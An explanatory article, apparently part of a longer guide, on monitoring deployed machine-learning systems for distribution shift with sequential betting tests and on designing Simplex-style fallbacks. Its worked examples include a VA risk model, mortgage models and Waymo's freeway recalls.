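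People should judge a monitor mainly by how many wrong answers it lets through and how many right ones it rejects. The test should use the deployed model and a realistic mix of ordinary inputs and several kinds of foreign ones, including some kinds that were not used to design or tune the monitor. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, any class the model gives it is wrong, so judging the monitor by errors is then the same as judging it by whether it detects foreign inputs.

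A condition monitor that protects a guarantee must also detect departures from the guarantee's conditions. The landing model's 78% success rate outside the specified approach path is only plausible performance. If the model keeps doing well there, the engineer can test that region properly and widen the certified regime. The monitor would then reject fewer good answers.

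## Detecting that conditions have changed over time

A monitor that checks inputs one at a time can miss a small change that affects all of them. Suppose a model uses patients' blood pressure, which follows a normal distribution, and a monitor flags values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, or 0.27% of patients. If everyone's blood pressure then rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the monitor still flags just 0.40%. But the average of 400 patients has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same rise moves that average by six standard errors.

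### What can change

*Distribution shift* can take several forms, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Take a lender's model that predicts which borrowers will repay their mortgages early:

- In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't. The lender attracts younger borrowers, but borrowers of any given age repay early as often as before.
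- In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less frequent, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. More borrowers repay early, and they have the same mix of ages and loan sizes as earlier ones who did.
- In *concept drift*, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Borrowers with large loans used to repay early most often, and now those with small loans do.

No monitor can detect pure concept drift without data on outcomes. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does everything the model computes from them, including its answers, its confidence and its internal activity. A monitor that uses only these will raise alarms at the same rate before and after the change. Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, which can warn of it, but *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) cautions that the size of the input change is not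 a reliable guide to the size of the concept drift.

### A national risk model during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate the risk that each of more than 5 million patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed a version trained on 2016 data and deployed in 2019. They calculated the scores from before deployment retrospectively.

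| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients who were admitted or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Patients classified correctly | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of admissions and deaths among flagged patients | 48% | 48% |
| Flagged patients who were admitted or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

By 2020 the model flagged about 18,288 more patients who were neither admitted nor died, and its predicted risks were on average about a quarter too high. Monitoring the average score or the accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Nor would counting the flagged patients, because the model always flags the top tenth.

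The share of correct flags fell by about a fifth, and nearly all of that decline is explained by a similar fall in the outcome rate. Many inputs also changed as patients moved from office visits to telehealth, but retraining the model without the most affected inputs didn't help. The model may not have become worse at finding patients in need. Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine measures can reduce admissions. If they did so here, admission became a poorer proxy for need.

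New conditions don't always make a model perform worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's blood-culture model for the year to September 2022 and found no drift, although 328 patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data.

### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

A hospital would rather learn of such a change within weeks than from a study years later. It could run an ordinary significance test every day at the 5% level, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the hospital can expect about 18 false alarms a year. If each test uses all the data collected so far, false alarms accumulate more slowly, but a hospital that keeps testing will eventually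 get one. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it requires an end date and makes every test less sensitive.

### A test that allows any number of looks

The alternative is to treat monitoring as a bet. Suppose a system's error rate should be at most 5%. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the rate is really 10%. After each case, the gambler's capital is multiplied by the probability of the result at a 10% error rate, divided by its probability at 5%:

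- For an error, the multiplier is 0.10/0.05 = 2.
- For a correct answer, it is 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947.

The test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. The gambler's average final capital therefore can't exceed 1 unit, whatever stopping rule the gambler uses. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were above 5%, the average capital would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often anyone looks. This result is called *Ville's inequality*. The cases needn't be independent, as long as the chance of an error never exceeds 5% given everything that came before.

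If the error rate is really 10%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207 per case. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 145 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 130 cases.

The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a problem. As *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out, a bet whose multiplier is always 1 is fair but never detects anything. In the example, the capital tends to shrink at any error rate below about 7.2%, so a true rate of 7% might never raise an alarm. A bet on 7% would detect it after about 800 cases. The gambler can split the starting capital between the two bets and keep the 5% limit on false alarms. With half the capital on each, detecting a 10% rate takes at most about 34 more cases on average.

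A long record of good performance also delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases with a 3% error rate, the capital is typically about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the test then needs nearly 1,700 cases to detect a rise to 10%. One remedy is to start a new bet at every case and add up the capital from all of them. This changes the guarantee, because the test will now eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 10,000, a false alarm takes at least 10,000 cases on average, and the test still detects a rise to 10% in under 500 cases on average.

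### How many loans, and which ones

A betting test can also distinguish a change in how often an outcome occurs from a change in which cases have it. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for early mortgage repayment. Suppose a model puts the odds of early repayment this month at 4 to 100 for one loan and 1 to 100 for another. If exactly one borrower repays early, the chance that it is the first is 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. If a fall in interest rates triples both odds, the chance is 12/(12 + 3), still 80%. A test that takes the number of repayments as given and bets only on which loans they are is therefore unaffected by such a refinancing wave.

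Xu replayed American mortgage data through research models, one retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. Monitoring started in January 2016. A test of the overall repayment level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, while a test of which loans were repaid raised none through August 2025. This suggests adjusting the predicted level rather than rebuilding the models. In April 2018, a more sensitive rule with a weaker guarantee against false alarms detected that the frozen model's scores had become less closely related to repayments, but the relation stayed within the tolerance Xu had set.

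The usual dashboard would have been hard to interpret, because the retrained model's monthly AUC still had 70% of its observed variance in simulations where the relation never changed.

### Betting against a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to a guarantee that may be wrong. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives a number to each state of a system, such as the position of a robot arm. B is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it doesn't rise from one step to the next. By the gambler's argument, a system that starts where B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region. But when developers learn B from data, it may rise on average in some states, especially if conditions change.

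At each step, the monitor multiplies its capital by 1 + λ × (change in B). It chooses λ based on earlier steps and caps it so that the capital can't become negative. If the certificate holds, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the capital reaches 20 and triggers a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. The method needs no model of how the system moves, but it assumes that the monitor can observe the full state and that the certificate and controller stay fixed during a run. The 5% limit applies to each run separately, so 100 runs could produce five false alarms on average.

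On two simulated systems with valid certificates, at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state raised an alarm. Tests on a robot arm covered six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, or 46%. Stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 22% under a rule that limits false alarms to 10% of runs, and to 11% under a looser rule that allows them in up to 27%. In some cases the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

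An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, not a prediction of danger. In one simulation, a disturbance invalidated the certificate and an alarm went off in 47% of runs, but none left the safe region.

### Betting against exchangeability

*Conformal test martingales* test whether new cases are still exchangeable with old ones, without requiring a limit on the error rate. They use the kind of ranking used in conformal prediction. For each new case, the test calculates a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error. It then finds the share of all cases so far that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. This share is the *conformal p-value*. If the cases are exchangeable, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

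The gambler can therefore multiply the capital by 1.2 when the p-value is below ½ and by 0.8 otherwise, as the two factors average 1. If a change makes 60% of p-values fall below ½, the capital reaches 20 after about 150 cases. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such bets to decide when a model needs retraining. The bets can use only the p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a bet that used the full data and stayed fair under exchangeability could never gain anything.

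The test can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a difference between weekday and weekend customers, and it can miss a harmful one. If the strangeness score uses only inputs, the test can't detect pure concept drift. New cases also join the comparison group, so a change that goes undetected for long enough starts to look normal.

### When outcomes are late or missing

When a model predicts events over the next 90 days, its accuracy can't be fully measured until those 90 days have passed. Until then, a team can estimate it from the inputs and the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple method. If the model is right on 90% of labelled cases, the team finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 82% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy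 is 82%. In the paper's tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

They also prove that no such method works for every kind of shift. To see why, suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have flu. Of those 100, 80 have a fever, as do 90 of the patients without flu. A model that predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever is right 89% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%.

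| Explanation | Fever patients who have flu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: another clinic has started to send its fever patients here | 47%, as before | 82% |
| Label shift: a flu wave has raised the share of patients with flu to 30% | 77% | 87% |

The inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume covariate shift.

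The estimate can also become wrong without changing. Suppose another virus replaces half of the flu cases and causes fever as often as flu does. The share of patients with fever stays at 17%, so the estimated accuracy stays at 89%. The true accuracy falls only to 86%, but the share of fever patients who have flu halves to 24%.

Data problems can give earlier warning than outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at one healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, while outcome records arrived later. Calibration often worsened before the systems became worse at ranking patients. Four systems are a small sample, but these signals take little effort to collect.

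### When the system changes its own outcomes

Even prompt and complete outcome data can mislead if the system's decisions affect the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into hospital without extra care, and the care keeps 15 of those 30 out. The records then suggest that only 15% of the flags were right, when in fact 30% were. A monitor may therefore raise an alarm because the care is working. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are low-risk and stop flagging them. Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts clinicians to place the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

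Sometimes acting on a model's decision means that nobody collects the data needed to check it. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, no human reading exists to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. A lender could likewise approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse.

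Random checks avoid the bias but slow detection. If radiologists read one X-ray in 50, collecting the 145 results needed in the betting example would take 7,250 X-rays. The wait would be far longer for a much rarer error.

### What regulators require

Regulators increasingly expect monitoring after deployment, but recent rules leave large gaps. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in draft guidance that makers of AI-enabled medical devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after approval, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. An FDA agenda lists the final version as a second-tier priority. The agency has finalised related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on how makers can get changes to a device approved in advance.

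The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, recommends that American banks keep monitoring their models and compare the outputs with real outcomes. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and lets them decide how often to monitor. It isn't enforceable, although regulators can act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI.

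The European Union has postponed many of its requirements for high-risk AI. Under a regulation adopted in June 2026 and in force since July, the rules apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The stand-alone systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). As an exception to the delay, since 2 August 2026 providers of AI in many regulated products have had to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*).

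Stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 have until August 2030 to comply with the postponed rules if they are intended for public authorities. Otherwise, the rules will apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them. But a model can drift without any modification, as the veterans' model did.

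## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. A recorded voice warned about the altitude and an instructor radioed three times, but the student couldn't respond. A separate automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The warnings were correct, but they would not have saved the pilot without a system that could act without the pilot's response.

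The response also has to be strong enough. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit and failed to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that the defect could let a car on faster roads detect water that might be too deep to cross and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

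### The Simplex design

The standard way to arrange a takeover is the *Simplex* architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that has a safety proof but may do the job badly or not at all, and a switch that selects which of them is in control. Aerospace engineers call the wider family of such designs *run-time assurance*.

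The switch to the simple controller is hard to time. As Hobbs and colleagues note, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The switch must therefore happen while the system is still in a *recoverable* state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

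Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, and its simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the switch checks ten times a second, it works like this:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action, such as speeding up by 2 m/s².
2. The switch works out where that would leave the car at the next check. The car would be 2.0 m closer to the wall and moving at 20.2 m/s, and would need another 40.8 m to stop.
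3. If the wall is more than 42.8 m away, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller brakes now.

On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop, so it hits the wall even though all three parts worked as designed. The braking figure belongs to the trusted base, and the dry road is part of the certified regime.

Some designs relax parts of this scheme. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that *shielding* changes or blocks individual actions and leaves the high-performance controller in charge. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the simple controller with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions,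 although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### What has to be proved

The attraction of Simplex is that developers can retrain the high-performance controller without repeating the safety proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is justified. Their guarantee has three conditions:

- The high-performance controller can't reach the brakes, motors or other actuators except through the switch.
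- The fallback keeps the system safe whenever the switch may call on it, except with a small probability η.
- At each step *t*, the set of actions that the switch permits contains no unsafe action, except with a small probability αₜ.

The chance of a safety violation is then at most η plus the sum of all the αₜ, whatever the high-performance controller proposes. With ten checks a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a risk of one in a million per step adds up to a limit of 3.6% per hour. The real risk may be much lower, because the sum counts overlapping errors more than once. But commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing alone could not show that the αₜ are small enough to meet that standard.

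The third condition concerns the whole set of permitted actions because repeated attempts can get an unsafe action past a switch that tests each proposal separately. Suppose such a switch passes 5% of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent, a planner that keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes will succeed within ten tries 40% of the time, and within 50 tries 92% of the time. This can happen by accident, since many systems simply try again after a rejection. The switch can avoid this problem by fixing the permitted set before it receives any proposals.

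Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every switch. Suppose a closed lane and an open one look so similar in fog that, for any rule, the chance that it lets the car in differs by at most 10 percentage points between them. A rule that lets the car into a closed lane at most 1% of the time can then let it into an open lane at most 11% of the time. The car can be both safe and useful there only with better information, such as a live map of closures.

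The fallback also must not share the main system's faults. Identical copies offer little protection against a design error (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged which way it was moving (Gilboy, *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, 2024).

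Aviation standards cover part of this. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 deals with run-time assurance for complex aircraft functions. American and European regulators have issued guidance on learned components, but the joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development, according to *GURU* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system but can't replace all confidence in its main controller.

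### The risk of the combination

Suppose a system is outside its certified regime 1% of the time. The monitor misses 20% of those moments, and 30% of the misses end in failure. Inside the regime, the system fails once in 10,000 moments. For a million moments, and a fallback that always works:

- The system is inside its regime for 990,000 moments and fails in 99 of them.
- It is outside for 10,000. The monitor misses 2,000 of these, and 600 end in failure.

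Undetected exits therefore cause about six times as many failures as normal operation, although they take up only 0.2% of the time. Making the system ten times as reliable inside its regime would prevent 89 of the 699 failures. Halving either the monitor's miss rate or the time spent outside the regime would prevent 300.

A reliability figure measured inside the regime can greatly understate the total risk, so a buyer should also ask for the other three numbers. The share of misses that end in failure is usually the hardest to obtain, because the developer has to find exits that the monitor missed.

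### Choosing a fallback

Stopping, the obvious fallback for a vehicle, is safe only where the vehicle can safely stand still. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that when the Waymo was at fault, it had nearly always been too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

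Moving out of the way can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In 2023 a self-driving car from Cruise stopped with a pedestrian trapped underneath it, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A fallback therefore needs its own certified regime, and the system has to switch to it before reaching a situation where the fallback is unsafe.

After an alarm, a system can switch to a simpler rule, which keeps the service going at lower quality. A hospital can replace a model's sepsis alerts with its ordinary checklist, and a delivery firm can return to last week's routes. Somebody should test the rule under the conditions that set off the alarm, since that is when people will use it.

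Declining to answer works for questions that can wait. A loan application can usually wait a day, but a patient with suspected sepsis can't. A nurse may also mistake a missing score for a low one. If a system declines 5% of 10,000 questions a day and each takes a person ten minutes, staff will spend about 83 hours a day on the declined cases.

Handing over to a person is the most flexible fallback, but people take over poorly when they have had little to do. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators to watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and to step in with skills that have faded from lack of use. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, and a car at 70 mph travels about 800 m in 26 seconds.

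That study involved short drives, so it can't show how months of trouble-free automation affect a driver's attention. Crash records suggest the effect can be serious. Gilboy reports that lax driver monitoring in Teslas played a role in 11 crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Such records leave out successful takeovers, so they don't give a failure rate. A safe design uses a simple controller to keep the vehicle safe until the person is ready, so it doesn't depend on a fast takeover.

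### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them twice in the following year. In April 2026 its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These faults need different repairs, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a fallback, while a car with the second fault recognises the closure but wrongly ranks another hazard higher. The report's field for the cause is blank, so the report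 doesn't establish how much each fault contributed.

A software update in June addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff give more help to cars that entered a zone. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

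The problem came back. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

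On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day. The DMV noted that the incidents had continued despite the earlier corrections. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

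The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day. The reported defect, that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, is consistent with either of the faults from the spring. Either way, the cars' own protection clearly failed, and the fallback that worked was a decision by people to take freeways out of the service. Waymo made that decision within a day in May, but in the autumn the nationwide pause came up to six weeks after the first reported incident.

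Reopening the freeways safely requires evidence of how the cars handle closures, which Waymo's good overall mileage record can't provide. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter at most one in 1,000 closures would again take about 3,000 independent encounters, real or realistically simulated, without a wrong entry.

A second recall on the same day concerned the return to normal driving. In May a Waymo stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, moved off and hit a car. Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November. The original Simplex design avoids such mistakes by leaving the simple controller in charge permanently after a switch, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out. That would be impractical for a taxi, and the paper adds a way to hand control back. The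 crash suggests that a car should wait for positive evidence that the reason for stopping has ended, such as a signal to go, rather than move off because it can no longer see that reason.

### When the fallback interrupts too often

Frequent fallbacks also disrupt other people. Disabled Waymos probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Operators therefore have a reason, sometimes a good one, to make an alarm less sensitive if it interrupts work.

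Suppose the monitor in the earlier calculation also raises a false alarm in 5% of moments inside the regime. A looser setting cuts this to 1% but raises the share of exits it misses from 20% to 40%. The table shows the failures per million moments if the fallback sometimes fails.

| | Strict alarm | Loose alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 57,500 | 15,900 |
| Failures without an alarm | 694 | 1,298 |
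| All failures, if 1% of fallbacks fail | 1,269 | 1,457 |
| All failures, if 2% of fallbacks fail | 1,844 | 1,616 |

Loosening the alarm makes the system more dangerous if fewer than about 1.5% of fallbacks fail, and safer if more do. Either way, interruptions fall by 72% immediately, while any extra failures may take months to notice. So a manager who judges the monitor by its interruptions will tend to loosen it too far, because their number is only a proxy for the monitor's burden and omits the exits it misses.

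A team can protect itself by testing any new threshold on recorded exits before using it, and by having someone who isn't judged on uptime approve the change. It can also reduce unnecessary fallbacks without weakening the guarantee. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable states. A more accurate description lets the switch wait longer. Improving the fallback also helps. If 0.5% of fallbacks failed instead of 2%, the strict alarm's total would drop from 1,844 failures to about 982, removing the reason to loosen it.
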